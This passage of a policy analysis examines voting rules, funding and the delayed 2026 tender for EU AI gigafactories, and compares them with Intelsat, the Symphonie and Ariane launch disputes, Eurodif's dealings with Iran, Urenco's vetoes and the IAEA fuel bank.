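The share is small, though. At the $2.50 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and with a euro worth a dollar, €100 million buys 40 million hours, or about 900 H100s running continuously for five years. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million hours. At a medium site, the Union and the host together would have 80 million hours in the first phase, but the first contract assigns half of the public time to ready-to-use AI services for buyers such as public administrations and small companies, which leaves 40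 million. At a large site they would have 160 million hours, with 60%, or 96 million, for developing and running models, which is enough for one such run in five years. Newer chips and bulk discounts should buy more computing for the same money, but the managed services that come with the hours may raise the price.

A buyer with enough hours may still not get them all at once. For very heavy jobs such as training a large model, the consortium has to provide a single undivided block of computing time, but only on a "best-efforts basis". Because other customers will also be using the machine, a government that wants the whole cluster for three months has no guarantee of getting it. This makes its access less certain for the work that a small national site couldn't do.

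Location is another protection. Every gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and a project that spans several countries can have at most one site in each. Each host gets investment and public orders in proportion to what is built there. If a project has one site with 40,000 chips and another with 10,000, the Union spends four fifths of its money at the first and one fifth at the second. Each host also has physical control over the machines on its territory, subject to EU law.

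A member state commits money to a site on its own territory and owes nothing if the Board selects no site there, according to EuroHPC JU's published answers to bidders' questions. The state may support a site elsewhere but does not have to. In effect, the fee *f* falls to zero when the state fails to win the main thing it wanted. A panel of independent experts also assesses the bids against published criteria, which limits how far a majority on the Board can favour its allies.

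A member can leave EuroHPC with six months' notice, but it remains bound by obligations that EuroHPC approved or took on before the notice. Once a state has committed to five years of purchases, leaving would save it little money, so the exit right is most useful before the contracts exist.

The rule on outside access applies to the whole site, including capacity that an American cloud company rents and resells. The company can run its own services there without meeting all of the site's sovereignty requirements, but its users still have to be screened. If a proposed deal with a non-EU entity raises security concerns, the governance body has to approve it first. The text doesn't define how serious a concern has to be, so whether a deal needs approval depends largely on who makes that judgement at each site.

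### Who decides on security-related use

The Governing Board sets specific rules for security-related projects that use the Union's own computing hours. These rules appear to fall under the Board's power to set the conditions of Union access. If so, the 55% and 65% thresholds apply. A militarily neutral country such as Ireland would need many other states to vote with it to stop security work, though the Commission could stop it alone.

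The Regulation contains no similar power over the hours that states buy for themselves. If Poland wanted to use its share for research with military applications, Ireland could vote on this only if it also funded the site and the work amounted to a change in the site's strategic purpose. According to the tender documents, some research is expected to be "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and this requires extra security. The documents don't require sites to be able to handle classified information, so the most sensitive defence work would probably have to be done elsewhere.

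The rules on releasing models are equally light. The Union may give free computing hours to open-model projects that it chooses by competition, and no state has the right to object on its own.

### Eighteen states signed

By the time the call for tenders opened in July 2026, 18 of the 27 member states had signed the joint procurement agreement that lets them buy computing hours through EuroHPC. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* divides them into prospective hosts and contributors. Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland want to host medium sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain want to host large ones. Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden signed as contributors to medium sites.

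Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia did not sign. Neither the launch announcements nor the press coverage explains why. Dislike of the voting rules is a possible reason, but a weak one, because all nine are still EuroHPC members and can vote on the programme and the choice of consortia without joining the procurement or paying for a site. They make up about 15% of the EU's population, so the 18 signatories and the Commission could outvote them.

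A simpler explanation is that these states lose little by waiting. The Union's computing hours are open to users in every member state, and are free for public bodies and for innovation work by small companies. A Dutch university could apply for time on a German gigafactory even if the Dutch government never contributes. The tender also lets non-host states buy hours later, under the terms of the procurement agreement. For a government without a strong domestic bid, this is a fairly good alternative to contributing now, and it exists because the Union pays half of the public share.

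France's commitment shows what the hosts want. On the day of the launch, the government offered to order €100 million of computing capacity for its public administrations, research and hospitals from the project selected in France. It said it would look for European partners to bring in more. A medium site requires a national contribution of €100 million in its first phase, so France could meet the requirement alone and hold half the votes in the site's governance. It would also pay nothing towards a site in Poland.

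### The tender from July to December

The scheme was behind schedule before the tender opened. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it in February 2025, and at one point officials expected to select the sites by the end of that year. The Portuguese outlet ECO reported in *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) that the Commission had expected four or five participants but received 77 proposals covering 60 locations. The planned public support later shrank from €20 billion to €10 billion, according to *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne. Česko zapojuje silné zbraně* in the Czech newspaper e15.

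EuroHPC published the call on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to 3 December after no bids had come in. The extension suggests that the organisers didn't expect enough complete bids by November. It is better evidence of trouble than the lack of bids, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for contracts of this size have little reason to submit early.

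On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium-site bids to 4 February 2027 but kept the 3 December deadline for large sites. It wrote on the page *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. A few days later the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the delay was very regrettable but that member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. Virkkunen hoped that projects could start within a year.

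The deadline for large sites then moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Both lots were therefore still open in early December 2026, and EuroHPC had not selected any site. The Commission still expected to award contracts in early 2027. After the award, a consortium has up to 18 months to get its first chips running, so even on that schedule some sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

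### Why the tender is late

The official explanation, that governments haven't finished arranging their money, fits the documents well. Under the 2026 Regulation, a member state must give EuroHPC its commitment to a site before the call opens. But in the tender specifications, dated two days before the launch, the annex for national commitments is empty, with a promise to fill it in by the opening date. More than three months later, EuroHPC was extending a deadline so that states could submit commitments. At least some governments seem to have signed the procurement agreement before securing the funds.

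Bidders have other complaints. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays another outlet's account, based on three unnamed participants in the process and some industry experts. Their main concern was that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. If this is right, it is a serious problem, because public buyers cover only a minority of the costs and a consortium has to find customers for the rest of its computing hours.

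They also worried about the public money, and the tender documents largely support that concern. Of the €5 billion that the Union may contribute, only €1 billion is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which the member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. Yet a bidder must already present a binding plan to expand to full size.

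With matching national funds, the firm public money comes to €200 million for a medium site and €400 million for a large one, or at most 5% and 10% of the estimated €4 billion minimum cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first phase is much smaller than the finished site. But payments begin only when the machines are running and are spread over five years, so the consortium has to borrow or invest nearly everything up front, with the public contracts as partial security.

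Two of the complaints look overstated. The report says public funding covers only the AI chips, but the definition of eligible costs also includes storage, networking, cooling for the equipment and essential software. It does exclude buildings, electricity and staff. The experts also objected to a requirement to split computing time equally between training models and using them, when demand is closer to 30% for training and 70% for use. In the tender documents, the 50/50 split applies only to the hours public buyers purchase at medium sites in the first contract. The split is between development platforms and ready-made services, and the platforms can also run finished models. The consortium can sell its remaining capacity in whatever proportions its customers want.

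Some of the frustration is with the process. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory near Prague, complained about unpredictable rules and paperwork in Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Its data centre is going ahead whether or not the bid succeeds, according to e15. EU support is therefore helpful to the company but not essential, and waiting a few more months for clearer terms would hurt it less than signing a bad contract.

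None of these accounts mentions the lack of a national veto. Officials talk about budgets and contracts, and bidders about customers, funding and delays. This and the lack of objections in the Council are some evidence that voting rules weren't the obstacle. The evidence isn't strong, because companies have no vote on the Board and so no reason to complain about how it votes. The scheme also requires little of the states most likely to demand a veto. A host that pays for most of its own site can block major changes there, and a state that loses the competition to host pays nothing.

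The eight contributors are a better test because they would be paying for machines in another country, usually with too small a share to block anything. All eight are in the lot for medium sites, whose deadline EuroHPC extended so that governments could submit their commitments. The contributors may not have caused the delay, since five prospective hosts are in the same lot and may have been the slow ones. If the hosts have committed their money by February and most of the contributors haven't, that would suggest states are much less willing to pay for a shared machine when they neither host it nor have a veto over it.

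## Intelsat: joining a satellite system that one member dominated

In the 1960s, many governments agreed to pay for shared communications satellites that they neither hosted nor had a veto over. The body that owned the satellites became known as Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation. The United States led its creation in August 1964. The founding agreement listed 18 other countries as prospective members, 15 of them in Europe, and gave the American member 61% of the votes.

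### Why the Europeans accepted

The United States could have built a satellite system alone and sold the service to everyone else. Forethought's review concludes that the country wanted the good publicity of an international body and was willing to give up some control to get it. Grosselin, in an article on American space policy from 1958 to 1972, argues that successive presidents put cooperation, especially with newly independent countries, ahead of short-term profit.

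European governments had no good alternative to the American offer. They had only just set up a joint rocket organisation, ELDO, and had no rocket that could put a communications satellite into orbit. If they refused, they risked becoming customers of a system that Americans owned outright.

Membership was also cheap. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the British government's printing of the treaty, gives an estimated cost of $200 million, which members split by fixed quotas. France and West Germany, with 6.1% each, owed $12.2 million each, Britain owed $16.8 million and the United States owed $122 million. The estimate excluded the cost of developing rockets. If the system went over budget, members could decline to pay more, but their quotas could shrink if others paid. A member could leave on three months'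 notice, but still owed money for contracts already signed.

The fee *f* and the outside option *O* in the test for joining were both low, so a European state could accept a fairly large expected loss from being outvoted.

### What the Europeans could block

A committee ran the system, and each member's votes equalled its quota. Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 law, was the American member and also managed the satellites for the other members.

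The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary business, so Comsat, with 61 percent of the vote, could win alone. Decisions on 14 listed subjects, including satellite types, budgets, launches and charges, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, which meant 73.5 percent. For some decisions about the first satellites, the margin dropped to 8.5 points if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

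These margins matched the quotas closely. The Europeans held 30.5% of the votes, while Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5% between them.

| Decision | Votes needed | Comsat alone (61) | Comsat with Canada, Australia and Japan (69.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| The 14 listed subjects | 73.5 | Fails | Fails |
| Some decisions on the first satellites, after 60 days | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |

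Nobody could pass anything on the listed subjects without Comsat, because all the other members together had only 39 votes. To block Comsat under the 12.5-point rule, opponents needed more than 26.5 of those 39. The five largest European members had 24.8, so they needed several smaller countries to join them. If Italy and Switzerland joined Canada, Australia and Japan in voting with Comsat, the decision passed. The votes of Britain, Canada and Australia were also enough for Comsat to win. Forethought notes that Britain had successfully pushed for European countries to be free to vote separately, which made a solid European bloc less likely.

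The 60-day rule covered the choice of satellites for global coverage, which the members hoped to achieve in 1967. It also covered budgets, contracts and launches for that system and for an experimental satellite in 1965. On these matters even a united Europe could cause only a two-month delay. But it could block decisions indefinitely on charges, technical standards for ground stations, Comsat's pay as manager and later generations of satellites. This division was a sensible compromise for a technology in which delay was expensive.

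Their collective veto didn't last. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's quota shrinking in proportion. Comsat's share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6%, so it would keep its own veto. But once newcomers on the committee held about 4.4%, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the 12.5 points without any European support. By the early 1970s Comsat's share had fallen to about 52%, which implies that newcomers held around 15%.

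In practice the committee settled most matters without a vote. The Europeans complained mainly about where Intelsat spent its money. Under the treaty, the committee was to spread contracts roughly in line with quotas when bids were comparable. But American companies had a head start, partly because they could use NASA's research, so European bids often couldn't compete. By the early 1970s the other members provided 48% of the capital, but Intelsat spent 92% of its money in the United States.

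### A date for new talks, but no expiry date

The 1964 terms were provisional because the governments wanted satellites in orbit quickly and expected to work out a permanent organisation later. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The members aimed to have the new treaty in force by 1 January 1970.

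However, the old terms stayed in force until a replacement took effect, so any delay would prolong Comsat's majority. The conference opened in 1969, governments signed the definitive agreement in August 1971, and it took effect in February 1973, more than three years late.

Even so, the scheduled talks gave the Europeans a reason to build up their own industry before they began. The talks also worried American officials. Two memos from the White House telecommunications office, in the file *INTELSAT Conference; Your Meeting with Leonard Marks on November 6, 1968* (O'Malley and O'Connell, 1968), describe a European regional system as a danger to Intelsat as a whole. France wanted to turn Intelsat into a loose grouping of three regional systems. The Soviet Union was planning a rival, Intersputnik, and the memos warn that looser American rules would help it.

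The United States eventually made large concessions. Under INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), each member's share followed its use of the satellites, so the American share would fall as other countries' traffic grew. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new Board of Governors, whatever its share. Comsat's management contract would end after six years, when an international staff would take over.

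Major decisions could pass with the support of at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes. Under that rule alone, the United States would have kept a veto even with its votes capped at 40%. The treaty removed the veto by also letting a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others on its side to block a decision.

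A shared AI facility could copy this arrangement, but five years would be far too long to wait for talks. If the compute used for the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold in that time. The members would also have to decide what happens if the talks fail. Keeping the old terms would favour whichever member they already suit. That member would face more pressure if the terms lapsed, but a lapse would favour the state that could best manage alone, which in 1969 was also the United States.

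### The conditions for launching Symphonie

The new treaty didn't settle the question of rival satellites. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat's Assembly, where each state had one vote, about technical compatibility and economic harm. The Assembly could only make recommendations, but the United States had the rockets and could refuse to launch a satellite it disliked.

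The US government had already made this a policy. Bundy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) records President Johnson's approval of the first version in September 1965. Rostow's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) contains the softer version that applied when France and West Germany asked for help. Under that version, the government could withhold rockets, parts or launches if it judged that the buyer would use them in ways inconsistent with a single global system. The same limits applied to experimental satellites, and officials "need not rely on the intention stated by the requestor".

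France and West Germany had merged two national projects into Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. Its supporters hoped it would win work for their industries and strengthen Europe's hand in the Intelsat talks. In 1968 the project's directors asked NASA to launch both satellites. NASA agreed, for a fee, provided the two sides could agree on the satellites' experimental character.

According to the usual historical account, the directors took this as a refusal to launch any later version meant for regular service. The first French reactions were milder. A telegram from the American embassy in Paris, filed with the White House memos, reports that the head of the French space agency personally thought the reply was good. A foreign ministry official also welcomed it, but regretted that the American definition of "experimental" was so narrow that it seemed to exclude regular government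 traffic.

The White House office knew how much power the rockets gave it. Its director, O'Connell, called launch services "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments to INTELSAT". The memo to the American negotiator advised against promising even Canada a launch before the conference, because France would immediately ask for the same.

Over the next few years the United States kept changing its conditions for launching European satellites. In October 1970 the State Department offered to launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat made a finding against it, which the Europeans understood to require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971 it instead required two thirds to vote in favour. With all 77 members voting, the Europeans would have needed 26 supporters under the first rule and 52 under the second. For a time Washington also linked launches to a large European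 contribution to the Space Shuttle. It dropped that link in September 1971 but said it would treat Intelsat's vote on a regional system as binding. The United States was giving up its veto inside Intelsat during this period, but because it controlled the rockets, what the treaty called a recommendation by Intelsat became almost a licence.

Europa II, the European rocket that was supposed to carry Symphonie, failed in November 1971, and its backers cancelled it in April 1973. American rockets launched the two satellites instead, in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* describes the condition attached to the launches: the owners could use the satellites for experimental and humanitarian purposes but not commercial ones.

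### How much this had to do with Ariane

In July 1973 European governments agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, crediting Symphonie with helping bring about the decision. André Lebeau, another former head of the agency, argued that Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions.

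Both had been part of the French space programme and had reason to tell the story this way. The final Symphonie contract can't have caused the July 1973 decision, because the two sides agreed it only in June 1974. Five years of shifting and uncertain terms could have influenced it. Europe had been working on a rocket since before the first American policy of 1965, so the conditions didn't create the ambition to build one, though they probably helped it survive Europa's failures.

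Ariane needed a lot of other help. Venditti (2019) blames the failure of Europe's earlier attempts on industrial, financial and political arrangements that became hopelessly complicated as member states added demands. France avoided this partly by promising to pay most of Ariane's cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious New Programs Planned*. The July 1973 deal also included a German-backed space laboratory and a British-backed maritime satellite, so each of the three largest countries got the project it wanted most.

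In 1970 Europe's chief negotiator had estimated that developing a European rocket would cost roughly $1 billion, while some other observers implied about half that. Both estimates predate Ariane's design, which was kept simple to avoid another overrun. Ariane first flew in December 1979, nearly six and a half years after the decision and eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie. Intelsat became a customer in 1983. Arianespace's *Launchkit SES Astra 1L* counts 38 Intelsat satellites launched on Ariane rockets from that year up to Galaxy 17.

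After the American clarification of September 1971, the members of the European space research organisation agreed to prefer European rockets as long as these cost no more than 125% of a comparable foreign one. The limit would not apply if the United States refused a launch. The Europeans were thus willing to pay up to a quarter more, on top of development costs, for a rocket that nobody else could withhold.

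For a shared AI facility, the nearest equivalent to the rocket is the supply of American-designed chips. If Washington attached conditions to what members could train on them, some members would probably start funding an alternative, as France did. But chips would be harder to replace than rockets. Ariane's designers could succeed with a simple rocket because customers mainly needed it to reach orbit reliably. If chips keep getting 1.6 times faster each year, however, a programme that took as long as Ariane to match today's best chip would produce one about a twentieth as fast as its newest rivals.

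### Where the comparison breaks down

Some proposals for a US-led AI project borrow Intelsat's voting rules, but a minority position was easier to accept in Intelsat because a telephone call needs a working connection at both ends. Every new member gave the existing ones more people to call, and if the United States had cut off France, Americans would have lost their calls to France too. The host of a shared AI facility, however, could cut off a member and keep full use of the model.

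A country that lost a vote in Intelsat also risked much less damage. It might pay higher charges or see a contract go to an American company. Losing a vote on an AI model could later expose a country to a cyberattack that uses the model, or to a foreign company that uses it to compete with the country's own industries. This makes *L* larger, so a fee and a voting rule that satisfied the Europeans in 1964 might not satisfy them now.

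Intelsat also kept the most sensitive uses largely outside the shared system. The definitive agreement barred Intelsat from providing specialised services for military purposes, and members could run separate satellites for national security without consulting it. Rostow's memorandum encouraged selected allies to use the American defence satellites under separate arrangements. Members would find it harder to separate the civilian and military uses of a general-purpose AI model.

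Rockets are the closer parallel, since the technology that launches a satellite can also deliver a nuclear warhead. The United States shared much less of this technology. The 1964 agreement gave members free use, within the Intelsat system, of inventions from its satellite contracts but excluded anything to do with launchers. A separate American policy from the same year restricted help with French missiles. Intelsat is therefore a reasonable precedent for a body that runs a finished model for its members' public services, but a much weaker one for a body whose members would vote on which frontier models to train.

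## Uranium enrichment: Eurodif, Urenco and the international fuel bank

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, but most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3–5%. Enrichment plants raise the proportion, and the same technology can raise it to the much higher levels used in weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and in 2004 its head asked a group of experts how states might share enrichment plants. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), estimates that ordinary reactor fuel has already had 60% of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A plant also costs so much that it makes economic sense only if it serves many reactors. States therefore have good reasons to want a secure fuel supply without each owning a plant.

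A 1946 American plan would have put uranium enrichment plants under international ownership. Europeans later set up two joint enrichment companies, Eurodif and Urenco, mainly to secure their own fuel. One Eurodif member never received the enriched uranium it had paid for, whereas Intelsat's members argued about votes and contracts.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif had a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France. France ran it and kept the technology to itself. The other members contributed money and received enriched uranium in proportion.

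Five European states founded Eurodif in December 1973, according to an Iranian letter that the IAEA circulated as *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010). Sweden left a few months later, and Iran, then ruled by the shah, took an indirect 10% stake through Sofidif, a joint company with France. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. The table combines the shares in that letter with those in a 1977 report for the US government, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

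| Share of Eurodif | 1977 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| France, including its part of Sofidif | 43% | 56.7% |
| Italy | 25% | 11.1% |
| Belgium | 11% | 11.1% |
| Spain | 11% | 11.1% |
| Iran, through Sofidif | 10% | 10% |

Italy cut its stake because its nuclear programme grew more slowly than planned. It had to take and pay for its share of the uranium whether or not it had reactors that could use it. A fixed share of access to a computing centre could become a similar burden if members had to pay for hours they didn't use.

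In February 1975 Iran also agreed to lend France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. A companion agreement entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output, the same as its share of the capital. These terms appear in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. By the mid-2000s the plant was supplying almost 100 reactors, so a tenth of its output would have fuelled about ten.

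### From cancellation to settlement

Iran broke the contract first. Early in 1979, as the revolution brought down the shah, it stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and stopped paying its bills. In June the new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enriched uranium. Eurodif's plant began operating the same year.

Eurodif and Sofidif claimed compensation through arbitration. To secure payment, they also asked a Paris commercial court to freeze up to nine billion francs that France owed Iran on the loan. Iran argued that a foreign state's funds were immune. An appeal court agreed in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 1984 and finally upheld the freeze in March 1989, reasoning that Iran had committed the money to a commercial activity. The loan, which should have given Iran some leverage over France, thus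 became an asset that the French companies could freeze.

The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that pro-Iranian militiamen holding eight French hostages in Lebanon had listed repayment of the loan among their demands, and that both governments denied any connection between the repayment and the hostages. France repaid a first $330 million in November 1986. In May 1987 Iran's parliament agreed to send the rest of the dispute to international arbitration, according to the energy newsletter MEES's *Financial and Banking News*.

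By 1991 Iran wanted uranium again. Its foreign minister came to Paris in July to settle the dispute, but the talks failed when Iran asked for enriched uranium as part of the deal. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* reports two French newspapers' explanations for France's refusal: Iran had no working nuclear power station, and so no obvious civilian need for the material, and France had just announced that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

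The two sides settled at the end of the year. Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation, partly through export insurance. Iran's return works out at about 3% a year, well below American inflation over the same period. Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif but never received any fuel from the plant.

### The French and Iranian accounts

According to France, Iran abandoned a contract, French companies lost money, and the settlement ended the dispute. The French government said the supply contract had expired in 1990. In April 2007 a spokesperson for the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) added that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium or access the technology. By then France was also blocking Iran's dividends from Sofidif under a UN sanctions resolution, so Iran could get neither fuel nor income from the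 plant, although it still owned a tenth of it.

Iran's 2010 letter says Eurodif took a billion-dollar loan from Iran at a crucial moment and then refused it any service. The letter treats this as part of a pattern. France had also kept 50 tonnes of Iranian uranium that a French firm was supposed to convert for enrichment, despite a ruling by a court in Lausanne. A German company stopped work on fuel for the Bushehr power station in 1980, when about 70% of it had been made. That same year, the United States refused to let an American company ship finished fuel for Tehran's research reactor or refund the more than $2 million Iran had paid.

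The letter leaves out Iran's own cancellation and the $1.6 billion Iran got back. For the 1980s, the French account seems clearly better, since Eurodif could hardly deliver uranium that Iran had renounced. The refusal in 1991 is harder to judge. The contract had run out during the dispute, but if the French newspapers were right, France also objected to what Iran might do with the material, and a new contract would not have removed that objection.

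The episode probably did make Iranian officials more reluctant to rely on foreign plants, but it can't explain everything they did. *Correcting Iran's Nuclear Disinformation* (Goldschmidt and Perkovich, 2007) lists years of secret work that Iran had a duty to declare, including centrifuge tests between 1999 and 2002. Inspectors also found a document on shaping uranium metal into weapon components. A guarantee of reactor fuel won't satisfy a government that wants to be able to build a bomb.

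### Three vetoes at Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, by contrast, shared the technology as well as the product under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in March 1970. They used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotopes. Their company, Urenco, runs plants at Capenhurst in Britain, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany.

A Joint Committee supervises the company. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so any of the three can block. The treaty text, in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), lists the decisions that need the committee's approval. The main ones are:

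- exports of equipment, materials or know-how from the three countries
- the sites of major installations
- safeguards and secrecy rules
- research programmes that the governments pay for jointly
- the ownership of the joint companies

The governments' vetoes don't cover ordinary commercial business, which the company's managers handle. The IAEA expert group found that this division of responsibility had never disrupted Urenco's industrial work. Having only three members also keeps the risk of deadlock fairly low. If each of the other two had an independent 5% chance of blocking a project, as in the earlier example, about 90% of projects would go ahead.

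For orders from customers in the three member countries, the treaty requires the joint companies to make their best efforts to supply them, even if that means building new capacity. If the companies lack the money to expand, the customer's government can cover the shortfall, and the companies must then deliver. Dutch power companies can therefore get fuel without the consent of the British and German governments, and the Netherlands can still block exports to customers it distrusts.

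Members with a plant on their own territory have further protection. After the treaty's first ten years, a member can leave on one year's notice, and the expert group expected that a departing member could take over the plant on its territory and keep it running. West Germany lacked this protection until the Gronau plant opened. According to the campaign group WISE, the German pilot plant had gone to the Netherlands because enrichment on German soil was politically sensitive at the time.

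A member that left Urenco would still find it hard to build new capacity. Since 1993 Urenco has designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its centrifuge research in Germany. Each of these countries has machines it could seize, but it needs the other two to replace or improve them. A shared AI facility could similarly place the main cluster in one country and the teams that develop training methods in others. The protection would be weaker if the host could copy the methods or hire the staff.

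Urenco's partners disagreed about many things. They originally planned to develop one type of centrifuge and invest equally in every plant, but they had already spent heavily on rival designs, so in 1974 they allowed each country to continue with its own. They also disagreed about when to build and how to sell. By the mid-1970s the host country was paying two thirds of the cost of a new plant, and its share later rose to 90%, before the partners brought everything back under single ownership. Their vetoes didn't halt the company's work, partly because each country could pay for most of its own expansion. But paying separately gave up some of the savings they had joined together to get.

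The Eurodif members outside France had less information and less control than France did. When the old plant had to be replaced with a centrifuge plant, they could take part in the broad decision but had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. Members of an AI facility would be in the same position if they paid for a new cluster without seeing the host's research.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

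By the early 2000s, more countries were interested in enrichment, and governments that worried about nuclear weapons wanted to limit the number of national plants. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) attributes the debate about who should own enrichment plants largely to this worry.

The IAEA expert group considered guaranteed supplies, shared ownership of existing plants and new joint plants. It thought the market worked well for most buyers. In two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. But a country couldn't buy on the market if all the suppliers' governments refused to serve it. The group suggested a reserve of fuel for such cases, perhaps with the IAEA as guarantor. It also saw a weakness in leaving a reserve with the existing suppliers, since the fuel would then be in the countries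 least trusted by worried buyers.

The IAEA's 35-government Board of Governors approved a fuel bank in December 2010. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large reactor, at a plant in Kazakhstan. Donors pledged $150 million to cover set-up and estimated running costs until 2036, according to the IAEA. The donors included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait and Norway.

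The IAEA will release fuel only if the country meets these conditions:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power station
- the country can't get fuel from the market, another government or any other source
- the agency's latest annual safeguards report found that the country had not diverted declared nuclear material
- the Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that country
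- the country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the fuel

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only as power reactor fuel and can't enrich, reprocess or re-export it without the agency's permission.

Under the rules that the Board adopted, the agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and only keeps the Board informed. The expert group had warned that if the Board had to approve each guarantee, a buyer would face 35 governments instead of one or a few. The governments agreed on the conditions in advance, so they don't need to vote on a particular country during a crisis. They keep some influence, because a country fails to meet the conditions while the Board is considering a safeguards issue there.

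Iran complained more loudly than any other government about Western suppliers, but it would not have qualified for fuel from a bank on these terms in the mid-2000s. The IAEA's director general reported in November 2003 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, and the agency's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council in 2006.

### Why states kept the right to enrich

The expert group had imagined that states would give up enrichment, at least for as long as the supply contract lasted, in return for guaranteed fuel. The bank does not require this, and the IAEA states that it does not affect members' rights to develop their own fuel plants.

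The group's report explains why a stricter deal had little chance. The NPT protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, subject to their promise not to acquire weapons. Many states without nuclear weapons already felt that the nuclear powers were restricting supplies and failing to disarm. The group thought these states would probably accept a ban on national plants only if it bound every state, including the nuclear powers, and only after further steps towards disarmament.

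A fuel bank also met only some of states' motives for enriching at home. It could reassure a government that had bad experiences with suppliers or wanted to depend less on foreigners, but it offered nothing to a government that wanted prestige, industrial spin-offs or cheaper production. Argentina, Brazil and Japan already had enrichment facilities, so the trade would have required them to give up an existing capability in return for emergency supplies they might never need.

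Iran seemed more open to foreign supervision than to giving up enrichment. When Russia proposed that Iran renounce enrichment and join a Eurodif-like plant on Russian soil, Tehran responded inconsistently. An Iranian official later suggested that France set up an enrichment consortium with Iran and supervise its work through Eurodif and its parent company Areva, the environmental group Bellona reported. In April 2026, Iran's foreign ministry was still refusing to send its enriched uranium "anywhere", according to Malay Mail's *Iran denies agreeing to transfer enriched uranium after Trump claim* (2026).

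### Which fear a veto cures

A state that joins a shared plant may fear that the other members will outvote it on how the plant is used, for instance by selling to a country it distrusts, or that it will be denied its own share. In the test for joining, *L* measures the first risk as the expected loss from lost votes, and the second risk lowers *p*, the chance that the body honours the member's share.

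Urenco's vetoes address the first fear fairly well. If two partners want to export centrifuges and the third objects, the export does not go ahead. The veto is enough because the objector only needs to prevent an action.

Iran's problem at Eurodif was the second fear, and a veto over the company's decisions would have done little about it. Iran needed uranium shipped, and a veto could not have forced anyone to ship it. The French government, not a shareholders' vote, stopped the delivery, and French law alone governed the plant. Iran could perhaps have used a veto to block Eurodif's budget until the uranium arrived. But that would have hurt Belgium, Italy and Spain, which had no part in the quarrel, and France could have changed the law to keep its plant running. If every member had held a veto over deliveries, Iran would have needed the consent of four governments instead of one.

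In the invented example from the start, suppose a veto eliminates the loss from votes and causes no delays. Joining is still worthwhile only if *p*, the chance of keeping access, is above 0.7, because the access share's value of 100, multiplied by *p*, must exceed the fee of 40 plus the outside option of 30. A government that sees a 35% chance of being cut off should therefore stay out, even with this veto.

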